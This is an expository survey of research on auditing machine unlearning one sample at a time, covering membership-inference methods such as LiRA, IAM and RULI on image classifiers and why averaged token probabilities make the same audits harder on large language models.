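# Do confidence-based tests of forgetting carry over from classifiers to large language models?

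## What it means to audit forgetting one sample at a time

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been part of its training. The main motive is privacy law, which lets people withdraw their data, but developers also want to remove copyrighted, outdated or harmful material. Researchers developed most tests of unlearning on classifiers, models that assign a label to an image or a table row. The most fine-grained test is the sample-level audit, which gives each training sample a verdict or score for how far the model has forgotten it, usually based on the model's confidence. It is much less clear whether such audits work on large language models, where a sample is a text of many interdependent tokens.

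Suppose a customer asks a company to delete her photographs after it has trained an image classifier on them. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "right to be forgotten", entitles her to erasure "without undue delay". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, lists this among the rights people exercise most and often complain about. Deleting the image files is easy, but *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), an expert report for the board, holds that the company must also delete the influence of those data points on the trained model.

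The company must also be able to show that it did so. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Accountability obligation*, organisations must demonstrate on request what they did and how effective it was. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed the legal and technical literature in *Models in the dark* and concluded that there is no standard way to do this for trained models. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that the provider owes the user evidence about her own data. An average over everyone who asked for deletion that month would not provide that evidence.

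### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

The forget set contains the samples whose influence the company has to remove, and the retain set contains all the other training samples. The surest way to honour the request is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers judge unlearning against this retrained model.

The standard is a little hard to define because retraining does not lead to one particular model. Training starts from random numbers and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models, with somewhat different confidence on the same photograph. An unlearned model therefore has to match the whole spread of models that retraining could have produced. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines exact unlearning as requiring the unlearned model to follow the same probability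 distribution as a model trained on the retain set.

Exact unlearning can take less computation than full retraining. The best known method splits the training data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each, and combines their answers. After a deletion request, the provider retrains only the sub-model whose shard held the deleted data. The provider has to plan for this before training, and each sub-model learns from less data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, add that the method can lose its computational advantage if the samples to delete are spread across most of the shards.

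Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and adjusts it. The provider might run a few training steps in reverse on the forget set to raise the model's error there, or train a little longer on the retain set and rely on the influence of the forget set fading. This costs far less than retraining but usually comes without any guarantee. Providers have a clear financial reason to use it, since Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4 once. Graßhoff and colleagues found lawyers and regulators divided over whether a person can insist on full retraining. Some scholars read Article 17 that way, while the French data protection authority accepts that a very high cost may justify refusing the request. If providers are going to use approximate methods anyway, the test of whether the model has forgotten the data matters a great deal.

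### Confidence, loss and membership inference

A classifier assigns a probability to each of its labels. For a photograph of a cat, it might return 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.03 for fox. Its confidence $p$ on this sample is the probability of the correct label, 0.90. The loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence, $\ell = -\log p$, or about 0.11 here. The loss rises to 0.69 at a confidence of 0.5 and to 4.6 at 0.01. Training lowers the loss on the training samples, so the model is usually more confident on them than on similar photographs from outside the training set.

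Membership inference uses that difference to decide from a model's behaviour whether a sample was in its training data. The simplest test sets a loss threshold and labels every sample below it a member. The true positive rate is the share of members the test correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold increases both. Researchers use the AUC to judge the test without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the test scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

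A single loss threshold for all samples works badly because some photographs are easy to classify. A clear picture of a car gets a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried a single threshold on an image classifier, with equal numbers of members and non-members. It was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, where its membership predictions should have been most reliable, it was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

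The remedy is to compare different models' confidence on the same sample. The tester trains extra models, called shadow models, some with the photograph in their training data and some without it, and records each model's confidence on the photograph. The tester then checks which group the model under test resembles more. For unlearning, Hayes and colleagues replaced the first group with models that had trained on the sample and then unlearned it. If the two groups' confidence values overlap completely, the tester can do no better than chance on that sample.

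Developers train a language model on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust it to give each token a high probability given the tokens before it. In pretraining, they usually go through a very large corpus once or a few times. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a much smaller collection and may repeat it many times. Hayes and colleagues, for example, made 15 passes over 1,300 examples.

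### Three different confidence gaps

Writers on unlearning use "confidence gap" for at least three quantities. The gap between sets is one model's average confidence on retained samples minus its average confidence on forgotten ones. The before–after gap is the original model's confidence on a single sample minus the unlearned model's confidence on that sample. Tiwary and colleagues build their audit on a version of this gap. The with–without gap is the difference in confidence on a single sample between models trained with that sample and models trained without it. It measures memorisation, the part of a model's behaviour on a sample that comes from having trained on it.

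These can differ widely. The numbers below are invented. The original model, which trained on all four photographs, stands in for "models trained with the sample".

| Photograph | Set | Original model | Unlearned model | Models trained without it | Before–after gap | With–without gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | forget | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B | forget | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
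| C | retain | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| D | retain | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The unlearned model's average confidence is 0.80 on both the forget set and the retain set, a gap of zero. That zero is hard to interpret, because a retrained model would have a confidence of about 0.95 on A, 0.35 on B and nearly 0.99 on C and D, which leaves a gap of roughly a third even after perfect unlearning. Part of that gap would exist without any memorisation, because C and D are easier pictures. Models trained without the photograph in question average 0.65 on the forgotten pair and 0.75 on the retained pair. A tester therefore can't tell what the gap should be without already having the retrained model.

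The before–after gap makes B look well forgotten and A almost untouched. The with–without gap reverses that ranking. Training on A had raised the model's confidence by only 0.04, and all of that increase is gone. The model is still confident on A because any decent classifier would be confident on such an easy picture. Training on B had raised confidence by 0.62, and about half of that increase remains. To measure how far a model has forgotten one sample, then, the tester needs an estimate of what its confidence would have been without that sample. Getting that estimate means training more models that leave the sample out, whereas the original model for the before–after gap already exists.

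### Under-unlearning and over-unlearning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, turn this comparison into a membership score for each sample. The score runs from 0, when the model's output rests only on what it has generalised from other data, to 1, when the output is still fully fitted to the sample. A sample meant to be forgotten is under-unlearned if it scores above 0, since some of its influence remains. A retained sample is over-unlearned if it scores below 1, since unlearning has suppressed something the provider meant to keep. In the table, the same procedure has left B under-unlearned and D over-unlearned in the same model.

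An average hides both results. Mean confidence over the two photographs meant to be forgotten fell from 0.98 to 0.80, which a reader could easily take for partial forgetting of each, although one is entirely forgotten and the other is not. The problem is worse with large sets. Carlini and colleagues describe two membership tests, one that identifies 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses on everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Their average accuracy is identical, but only the first exposes anybody. An unlearning method that leaves one record in a thousand fully intact would look just as harmless on average.

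When Hayes and colleagues attacked unlearned image classifiers with one decision rule for all samples, the attack's accuracy against the two best unlearning methods was below 55%, close to guessing. With a separate rule for each sample, its advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. Every method they tried also left some forgotten samples easier to identify as training data than before unlearning. Audit results also depend on which samples are chosen. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that models memorise some samples far more than others, and that a randomly drawn forget set consists mostly of the less memorised, safer ones.

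Unlearning can harm retained data in more than one way. One of the methods that Hayes and colleagues tested made membership inference work better on nearly 70% of the retain set. This reduces the privacy of people who had not requested deletion, and it differs from over-unlearning, where the model does worse on data it should have kept. (Hayes and colleagues use "over-unlearning" to mean pushing the loss on a forgotten sample so high that the sample stands out.) For language models, *PreUnlearn* (2026) reports that the damage shrinks as texts get further in meaning from the forget set, but remains visible beyond the direct target and varies a lot between forget sets.

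### What a transfer to language models would require

A sample-level audit that works on classifiers would have to do four things to work on language models. It could fail at any of them, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

A per-sample audit has to give higher scores to texts that still influence the model than to texts that do not. AUC measures how well it does this when each text either influences the model or does not, as is the case after exact unlearning. After approximate unlearning, texts can influence the model to different degrees, and the scores should rank them by how much influence remains.

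Auditing one sample at a time requires score thresholds that keep the same meaning across samples and models. Suppose all forgotten texts score 0.6 and all retained texts score 0.9. The AUC is 1 because the scores fully separate the two groups, but if 0 means complete forgetting, every deletion has failed. Wang and colleagues warn against using AUC for approximate unlearning for this reason. A provider answering one customer needs a threshold that works for her text, and a threshold tuned on one model may be wrong for the next. Even between two image datasets, Wang and colleagues had to change the threshold below which a retained sample counts as damaged.

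In practice, an audit has to take much less compute than retraining. A provider with enough compute to retrain for the audit could give the customer the retrained model and skip the unlearning. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 small image classifiers for their per-sample tests. Nobody will pretrain a large language model 256 times to answer deletion requests, so an audit that needs many shadow models would be confined to fine-tuning or to small models, however accurate it is.

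Finally, a pass has to mean that the information is gone, or at least as absent as it would be from the retrained model. Retraining will leave a deleted record's address in the model if a retained news article gives the same address. This requirement is probably the hardest of the four to establish, because a model can pass for the wrong reason. Testers often count a deletion as successful when membership inference does no better than 50%. Shrishak objects that a well-built model resists membership inference anyway, so the provider would get the same result without deleting anything. A model can also pass because the test is weak. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) accordingly treats an audit as an attempt at refutation. It examines methods that promise that no outcome is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with the unlearned model as with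 one made from the retain set alone, or the other way round. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that allows a factor of about 1.1. The audit computes a lower bound on the true $\varepsilon$. A bound above the promised value refutes the promise, but a bound below it doesn't establish whether the promise holds or the auditor needed a better test.

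## Evidence from classifiers, where the method was developed

Most sample-level audits of classifiers build on the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues, which turns the comparison with shadow models into a formal statistical test. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test at any fixed false positive rate divides the probability of the observed model if it trained on the photograph by the probability if it did not, and compares the ratio with a threshold. Nobody can calculate the probability of a whole neural network, so LiRA instead calculates the ratio for the network's confidence on the photograph, which is a single number.

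### From confidence to a likelihood ratio

*GLiRA* (2024) describes the procedure in roughly these steps:

1. Train shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the photograph (IN models) and half without it (OUT models).
2. Convert each model's confidence $p$ on the photograph to a logit, $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Confidence values bunch up near 1, while logits spread out into something close to a bell curve.
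3. Fit a normal distribution to the logits of each group. This takes four numbers, a mean and a variance for IN and for OUT.
4. Compute the logit $\phi$ of the model under test and divide its density under the IN curve by its density under the OUT curve:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

5. Call the photograph a member if $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold, which the tester picks to get an acceptable false positive rate.

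In an invented example, the OUT logits centre on 0.41 (a confidence of 0.60) and the IN logits on 4.60 (a confidence of 0.99), both with a standard deviation of 1. If a model's confidence is 0.95, its logit is 2.94, which is about 6.4 times as likely under the IN curve as under the OUT curve. At a confidence of 0.70, the ratio drops to about 0.001, so the tester can be fairly sure that the model never saw the photograph.

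LiRA takes a lot of computing time. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, trained 512 shadow models for it and needed about 4.8 hours of GPU time per photograph. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of 60,000 small colour photographs each, in 10 and 100 classes. A faster "offline" version, which *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) also describes, trains no IN models. It only checks whether the confidence is unusually high for a model that never saw the photograph. In Gu and colleagues' tests, it took about ten minutes, but the AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.91 to 0.83 on CIFAR-100. Their own shortcut trains one IN model and one OUT model and shows each 100 flipped, rotated or shifted copies of the photograph. It matched the full attack's AUC in a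 little over half an hour.

Wang and colleagues argue that neither version suits unlearning. The offline version tends to misclassify easy photographs as members of the training set, so a successful deletion can look like a failure. The full version requires new models for every new request. Both also assume that a sample is either in the training set or not, which holds only for exact unlearning.

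### Placing the unlearned model between two others

Their alternative, Interpolated Approximate Measurement (IAM), uses the provider's original model as the example of a model that fitted the sample. IAM therefore needs only shadow models that never saw the sample, and can work with just one. It then estimates how far the unlearned model lies along the path from the shadow model to the original.

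The path runs along a transformed scale. For a confidence $p$, the response is

$$r = -\log(-\log p).$$

Since $-\log p$ is the loss, $r$ rises by one whenever the loss shrinks by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. This stretches the region near full confidence, where easy samples crowd together and where small differences in confidence can still separate a fitted sample from an unseen one. Here is an example with one sample and two possible results of unlearning:

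| Model | Confidence | Loss | Response $r$ | Position by raw confidence | Position by $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow model | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.67 | 0% | 0% |
| Unlearned, result A | 0.70 | 0.357 | 1.03 | 26% | 9% |
| Unlearned, result B | 0.95 | 0.051 | 2.97 | 90% | 58.5% |
| Original model | 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.60 | 100% | 100% |

The shadow model's loss is about 51 times the original model's, 10 times result B's, and only 1.4 times result A's. On raw confidence, result B looks almost like no unlearning, but on the response scale the model has moved a good part of the way from the original toward the shadow model.

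These percentages are positions on the scale, and the IAM score takes two more steps. IAM places $m$ levels between the shadow response and the original response (Wang and colleagues use $m = 100$):

$$r_i = \frac{m-i}{m-1}\, r_{\text{shadow}} + \frac{i-1}{m-1}\, r_{\text{original}}$$

Different shadow models would give slightly different values at each level, so IAM fits a distribution there, a skewed bell curve known as the Gumbel distribution. It then computes $q_i$, the probability that the unlearned model's response exceeds a random draw from level $i$, and takes a weighted average that leaves out the last level:

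$$\text{Score} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} i\, q_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} i}$$

The weights are larger for levels nearer the original model. Without them, a fully forgotten sample would score too high, because even a typical unseen response has about an even chance of exceeding a random draw from level 1. If the distributions had no spread, result A would score about 0.01 and result B about 0.35, but real spread changes these scores. The formula reduces to offline LiRA when $m = 2$ and a normal distribution replaces the Gumbel.

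With only one shadow model, IAM cannot measure the spread between models, so it uses the spread of that model's responses across different samples instead. Wang and colleagues justify this by capping the response, which puts the same upper bound on both kinds of spread. But two spreads with the same upper bound can still differ, so the substitution has to be judged by how well the scores work in practice. With the constants they typically use, the cap also moves result B from 58.5% to about 66% of the way along.

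### How well the scores separate forgotten from retained samples

To test IAM on exact unlearning, Wang and colleagues removed 500 random samples from a training set, retrained the classifier without them, and checked whether the scores ranked retained samples above forgotten ones. They repeated this with ten different forget sets on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 (a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10), and Purchase (a table of customer records). Every method had at most one shadow model, and LiRA used the original model as its IN model.

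| Dataset | Accuracy on unseen data | AUC, loss only | AUC, LiRA | AUC, IAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| CINIC-10 | 86% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Purchase | 95% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

IAM does best on all four datasets, but the choice of dataset matters much more than the choice of method. Wang and colleagues attribute this to generalisation. All the classifiers get nearly 100% of their training data right, but on CIFAR-100 they get only 72% of unseen photographs right, so training on a photograph noticeably changes the model's output for it. On CIFAR-10, a model usually classifies a photograph correctly even if it never saw it in training, so the test has little to detect. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for LiRA, whose success closely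 follows the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. Four is a small number of datasets, and accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 and Purchase differ by one point in accuracy but seven points in AUC.

These models were retrained without the deleted data, so the low figures are not due to incomplete unlearning. An AUC of 0.67 means that a randomly chosen forgotten photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen retained one about a third of the time. A provider could hardly use such a score to prove to a customer that her data was deleted, even though it was.

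IAM seems robust to a poor shadow model. Training the shadow model on CINIC-10 instead of CIFAR-10 lowered the AUC on CIFAR-10 by about two points, and on CIFAR-100 the method still worked with shadow networks of a different design that reached only 50% accuracy. Using more shadow models, up to 128, helped little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training even one may take more computation than exact unlearning, so IAM saves computation only if the shadow model is reused for many requests. They also adapted IAM to Llama 2, a language model, after changing how it treats low confidence.

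Deleting a whole class instead of random samples brought the AUC close to 1, even for a test that used the loss alone. A classifier that has never seen a class can't predict it, so its confidence on those samples drops sharply. High scores on class deletion are therefore weak evidence that an audit could detect whether a model has forgotten one customer's photograph.

### Partial forgetting

Exact unlearning only tests whether an audit can distinguish samples that are in a model's training data from samples that are not. To test audits of approximate unlearning, Wang and colleagues needed samples with a known degree of forgetting, which nobody can observe directly. They used gradual learning as a substitute. They took ten shadow models that had never seen the original model's training data, continued training each on that data until it matched the original's accuracy, and saved 20 checkpoints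 along the way. They assigned every training sample a true score of 1/20 at the first checkpoint, 2/20 at the second, and so on up to 1.

They then measured the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). IAM reached 0.48 on CIFAR-10, 0.65 on CINIC-10 and 0.71 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.25, 0.45 and 0.64 for LiRA. A newer membership attack had nearly matched IAM on exact unlearning, but its correlation was negative on two of the three datasets. A method that can tell whether data was in the training set may therefore still fail to measure how much of that data has been forgotten.

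The substitute has weaknesses that probably affect every method in the comparison. A network learns easy photographs early and odd ones late, yet at any checkpoint all of them get the same "true" score. Some of the missing correlation may come from this labelling rather than from the audits. The checkpoints also come from a model that is still learning, and an unlearning method that raises the loss on a few samples may leave a network in a different state from one that hasn't finished learning them.

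Wang and colleagues then scored seven approximate methods used to delete a whole class. On CIFAR-100, the forgotten samples averaged 0.01 in retrained models, 0.32 after further training on the retain set, and 0.59 after training steps in reverse on the forget set. On CINIC-10, further training did almost as well as retraining (0.01), while reversed training left an average of 0.68. Retained samples should score 1 by definition, but even in the retrained models they averaged only 0.81 and 0.72 on the two datasets, so the cut-off for a damaged retained sample had to vary between datasets. Wang and colleagues set it at 1.5 minus the model's test accuracy, after testing seven constants against exactly retrained models. Anyone without a retrained model has to assume that 1.5 is still the right constant.

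### Testing the samples that are hardest to forget

Naderloui and colleagues think that earlier audits overstated how well unlearning works because they tested the wrong samples and did not separate privacy from efficacy. Their framework, RULI, tests the two separately. For privacy, it tests whether an outsider with access only to the unlearned model can tell a deleted sample from one that was never in the training data. For efficacy, it tests whether an evaluator can tell the unlearned model's output on a deleted sample from a retrained model's output on a sample left out of training.

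For each target sample $z$, RULI compares three groups of shadow models. Those in $Q_u$ trained on $z$ and then unlearned it. Those in $Q_h$ never trained on $z$ but did go through unlearning of other samples. Those in $Q_R$ never trained on $z$ and went through no unlearning. The two tests are

$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{p(\theta_U \mid Q_u)}{p(\theta_U \mid Q_h)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Psi(z) = \frac{p(\theta_T \mid Q_u)}{p(\theta_T \mid Q_R)},$$

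where $\theta_U$ is the unlearned model. The test model $\theta_T$ gives the unlearned model's output if $z$ was deleted and the retrained model's output if $z$ was never included. $\Lambda$ measures privacy leakage and $\Psi$ efficacy. The earlier audit by Hayes and colleagues compared $Q_u$ with $Q_R$ and used the result for both purposes. Naderloui and colleagues found that this can mislead, because unlearning also shifts the model's output on samples it has never seen. RULI also drops the assumption of a normal distribution and fits a smooth curve to the observed values instead.

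The other change is the choice of targets. Naderloui and colleagues used LiRA to find photographs that a model had strongly memorised, and mixed 600 of these "vulnerable" samples with 600 weakly memorised ones in the forget set. They then used 90 shadow models to attack an unlearning method that runs training in reverse on the forget set and then repairs the model on the retain set. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack correctly identified 7% of deleted samples when these were random CIFAR-10 photographs (AUC 0.56), 23% of the vulnerable samples in the mixed set (AUC 0.76), and none of the weakly memorised ones.

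RULI changed both the statistical test and the choice of targets used in the older audit by Hayes and colleagues, and a comparison shows how much each change contributed. Both were tested on Scrub, an unlearning method that pushes the model away from its original predictions on the forget set and keeps it close to them on the retain set. At the same false positive rate, the older audit identified 1.1% of deleted samples. Replacing only the statistical test raised this to 1.7%, replacing only the targets raised it to 8.6%, and replacing both raised it to 11.8%, so most of the improvement came from the choice of photographs to test. RULI also needed less computation. For 1,200 targets, it used about 36 times as much as one shadow model, compared with an estimated 270 times for the older audit.

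The two questions can have opposite answers. One method, $\ell_1$-sparse, removes the network's smallest weights and retrains the rest on the retain set. The resulting model leaked almost nothing in the privacy test (1.4%), but the efficacy test picked out 23% of the deleted samples. An outsider could therefore learn little about who had asked for deletion, but an evaluator could easily see that the model behaved differently from a retrained one.

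### What happens to the retained samples

Approximate unlearning also lowers accuracy on vulnerable samples that the model is supposed to retain, a form of over-unlearning concentrated in unusual data. Naderloui and colleagues measured accuracy on the vulnerable photographs in the CIFAR-10 retain set. A retrained model got 96% of them right, while models from four approximate methods averaged 65%, with $\ell_1$-sparse lowest at 45%. Accuracy on the whole retain set, which is what researchers usually check, was between 94% and 98% and would not have revealed most of the damage. On the vulnerable samples in CIFAR-100, the retrained model scored 99% and the approximate methods 80%.

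Gu and colleagues looked at the privacy of retained samples instead. They used differentially private classifiers, whose training is guaranteed to limit how much any one sample can affect the result. This implies, roughly, that no membership test on a sample should have a true positive rate more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false positive rate. With $\varepsilon = 2$, all three unlearning methods they tried pushed some retained samples over that limit, and more samples exceeded it when the forget set consisted of the most exposed samples. This fits the privacy onion effect, in which removing the most exposed layer of data exposes the next. For each sample, they took the highest ratio over many thresholds, estimated from about 250 models trained with the sample and 250 without it. Taking the highest of many noisy ratios tends to overstate the risk, so some of the violations may be due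 to chance.

Even perfect unlearning may have a similar effect. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, retrained classifiers from scratch and ran the same membership attack before and after. The share of retained samples that the attack correctly identified as members rose from 80% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and from 72% to 83% on TinyImageNet, a set of more varied photographs. These figures don't show how often the attack wrongly identified non-members as members. If it labelled more samples as members overall after retraining, the real loss of privacy would be smaller. But if retraining itself makes retained samples easier to identify, an auditor who finds this effect can't attribute all of it to a faulty approximate method.

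Fu and colleagues also built an attack that compares a model's predictions for a sample before and after unlearning. On TinyImageNet, after exact unlearning by retraining only the affected shards, the attack sorted samples into forgotten, retained and never seen with about 96% accuracy. The leak comes from access to both versions of the model, so the unlearned model alone may reveal nothing. An auditor who measures the change in confidence between the two versions needs the same access.

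### What an audit can establish statistically

A score for one sample has no margin of error. Sarmasarkar and colleagues give up verdicts on individual samples in exchange for a result with a fixed confidence level. In each run, they randomly choose half of a pool of candidate samples, train a model on that half and the retain set, and then unlearn that half. An auditor examines the unlearned model and guesses whether each candidate was in the training set, skipping the uncertain ones. For most methods on CIFAR-100, the auditor made 3,000 guesses from 4,500 candidates, so chance alone would give about 1,500 correct. If the auditor does better than a given $\varepsilon$ allows, Sarmasarkar and colleagues can reject that value, and every smaller one, with 95% confidence.

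Methods without a guarantee did badly. The audit put $\varepsilon$ above 81.5 for further training on the retain set and above 79.5 for reversed training on the forget set. The highest lower bound, 142.5, was for a method based on second derivatives of the loss. Its mathematical guarantee holds only if the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped), and a neural network's loss isn't, so the guarantee didn't apply.

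The bound of 80 covers the removal of about 2,250 samples together, so it is less alarming for the customer than it looks. If the samples' effects simply added up, an $\varepsilon$ of a few hundredths per sample would be enough to produce it. The result also describes a procedure observed over many runs, not the particular model that a provider has released.

Low bounds are harder to interpret. The audit gave one certified method a bound near zero even when its stated $\varepsilon$ was 100,000, which is effectively no guarantee. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested simple convex problems, where they expected the audit to be tighter, to find out how much of that gap came from weak guessing. On one of these problems, two versions of the audit found bounds of about 1.2 and 2.5 for a stated $\varepsilon$ of 10, still well below the stated value. The bound also varies with the data. Reversed training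 had a bound of 79.5 on CIFAR-100 but only 0.17 on a small network trained to predict Shakespeare's text character by character.

### Information that confidence does not reveal

All these audits examine the model's outputs. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) show that a model can do well on such a test even when every layer except the last is unchanged. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier that was supposed to forget one class, froze everything except its last layer, and trained that layer to copy the original model's predictions with the forgotten class blocked out. This took six seconds. On a membership attack, the resulting model scored closer to a retrained model than did any of five published unlearning methods. The approach also worked reasonably well when the forget set was 500 random photographs from each class, with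 an attack success rate of 77%, against 75% for a retrained model.

Information retained in the lower layers is easy to recover. Jeon and colleagues gave several unlearned models a new last layer and trained only that layer on 2% of the data. Models unlearned with three published methods then recognised more than 82% of test images from the forgotten class. After the same procedure, a model retrained without that class recognised at most 41%.

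To measure this residue, they proposed the Information Difference Index (IDI). For each layer $\ell$, it estimates the mutual information $I(Z_\ell; Y)$, which is how much the layer's activations $Z_\ell$ reveal about whether an image belongs to the forget set ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$). The estimate comes from a small network trained to tell the two groups apart from the activations. The index adds up the excess over a retrained model and divides it by the same excess for the original model:

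$$\text{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \left[ I(Z_\ell^{\text{unlearned}};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\text{retrained}};Y) \right]}{\sum_\ell \left[ I(Z_\ell^{\text{original}};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\text{retrained}};Y) \right]}$$

An index of 0 means the unlearned model matches a retrained one, 1 means its layers hold as much information as before unlearning, and negative values mean unlearning removed more than retraining would have. The last-layer trick scores exactly 1. On the same task, SalUn, a published method that adjusts selected weights, scored 0.94, and further training on the retain set scored 0.67. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, one method came within a point of the retrained model on the membership attack but still had an index of 0.70.

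The IDI does not replace a sample-level audit, because it describes the forget set as a whole. It also needs access to the model's internals and, in its standard form, a retrained model for comparison. Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model as the reference when no retrained model is available, but a value of 0 then means only that the two models are alike.

Auditors can find some traces of deleted data in a model's output if they look beyond the correct label. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) studied methods that delete a whole class, which had looked like the easiest case to audit. A model that was never trained on cars must assign a picture of a car to other classes. The ICML version of the paper (2026) gives the example of a retrained model that classifies cars as trucks. Many unlearning methods lower the probability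 of "car" without reproducing this shift to similar classes. Confidence in the correct label is then close to zero in both the unlearned and the retrained model, so the unlearned model passes a test based on that confidence. An attack that uses the probabilities of similar classes can still detect the deleted samples, and did so against existing methods on several image datasets. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues reduced the leak by training the unlearned model to spread its probability over the remaining classes according to their similarity to the deleted one, as a retrained model would.

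## Why the probability of a text differs from the confidence in a label

An audit of a classifier starts from one number, the probability of the correct label. A language model instead gives a probability to each token of a text in turn, and the auditor has to combine these into a score. Most auditors take an average, which can hide the probabilities of the few tokens that somebody wanted deleted.

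### From token probabilities to the confidence of a text

Let a text consist of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$. The model's probability for the whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token after all the tokens before it:

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 give a text probability of 0.09. Further tokens can only lower the product, so it depends heavily on length. At 0.3 per token, a text of 100 tokens has a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-53}$. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers average the logarithms:

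$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{-L}, \qquad \text{confidence } c = e^{L} = P(x)^{1/T}$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. The confidence is the inverse, 0.25, which is also the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The mean loss is $-L$, so a lower loss, a lower perplexity and a higher confidence all describe the same change.

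The probability of a text behaves differently from a classifier's confidence. The image classifiers in the earlier audits labelled nearly all their training data correctly, so a confidence near 1 was normal for a fitted sample. Language models reach no such common level on their training texts, because most sentences could continue in several ways. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained small language models for 60 passes over web pages, news articles or Wikipedia articles. The models guessed the next token correctly 44%, 48% and 66% of the time on texts they had trained on, and 28%, 31% and 50% of the time on unseen ones. Accuracy was 16 or 17 points higher on training texts in each collection, yet it was still higher on unseen Wikipedia articles than on news articles used in training. A single confidence threshold therefore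 cannot show that a text has been forgotten.

### How an average dilutes a secret

Suppose an email of 100 tokens contains an access code of 8 tokens. Training on the email raises the probability the model gives each code token from 0.1 to 0.9, while the probability of each of the other 92 tokens stays at 0.3. The log-probability of the whole email rises by $8 \log 9$, or 17.6, but confidence is based on the average log-probability per token, so it rises only from 0.27 to 0.33. The chance that the model generates the code after the preceding text is the product of the eight token probabilities, which rises from $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million, to $0.9^8$, or 43%.

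Different changes to a model can also produce the same confidence. The last two rows below show a model that has become better at predicting ordinary emails without learning the code, and a model whose developer tried to make it unlearn the email but only made it worse at predicting the ordinary tokens.

| Model | Each ordinary token | Each code token | Confidence of the text | Chance of generating the code |
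|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the email | 0.300 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 1 in 100 million |
| After training on the email | 0.300 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 43% |
| After training on similar emails | 0.363 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1 in 100 million |
| After failed unlearning | 0.248 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 43% |

An auditor who checks only the text's confidence would pass the last model, because its score is back where it was before training. The problem gets worse as the text gets longer. In a 1,000-token email, learning the code would raise confidence from 0.297 to 0.303.

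Real models show a similar dilution, although the pattern is less tidy. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model, for three passes over 10,000 educational texts. They then compared its loss on each token with the original model's, both on those texts and on 10,000 unseen texts from the same source. The loss fell by an average of 0.393 on the training texts and 0.331 on the unseen texts. About five sixths of the fall on the training texts therefore came from learning the collection's subject and style, which also helped with the unseen texts.

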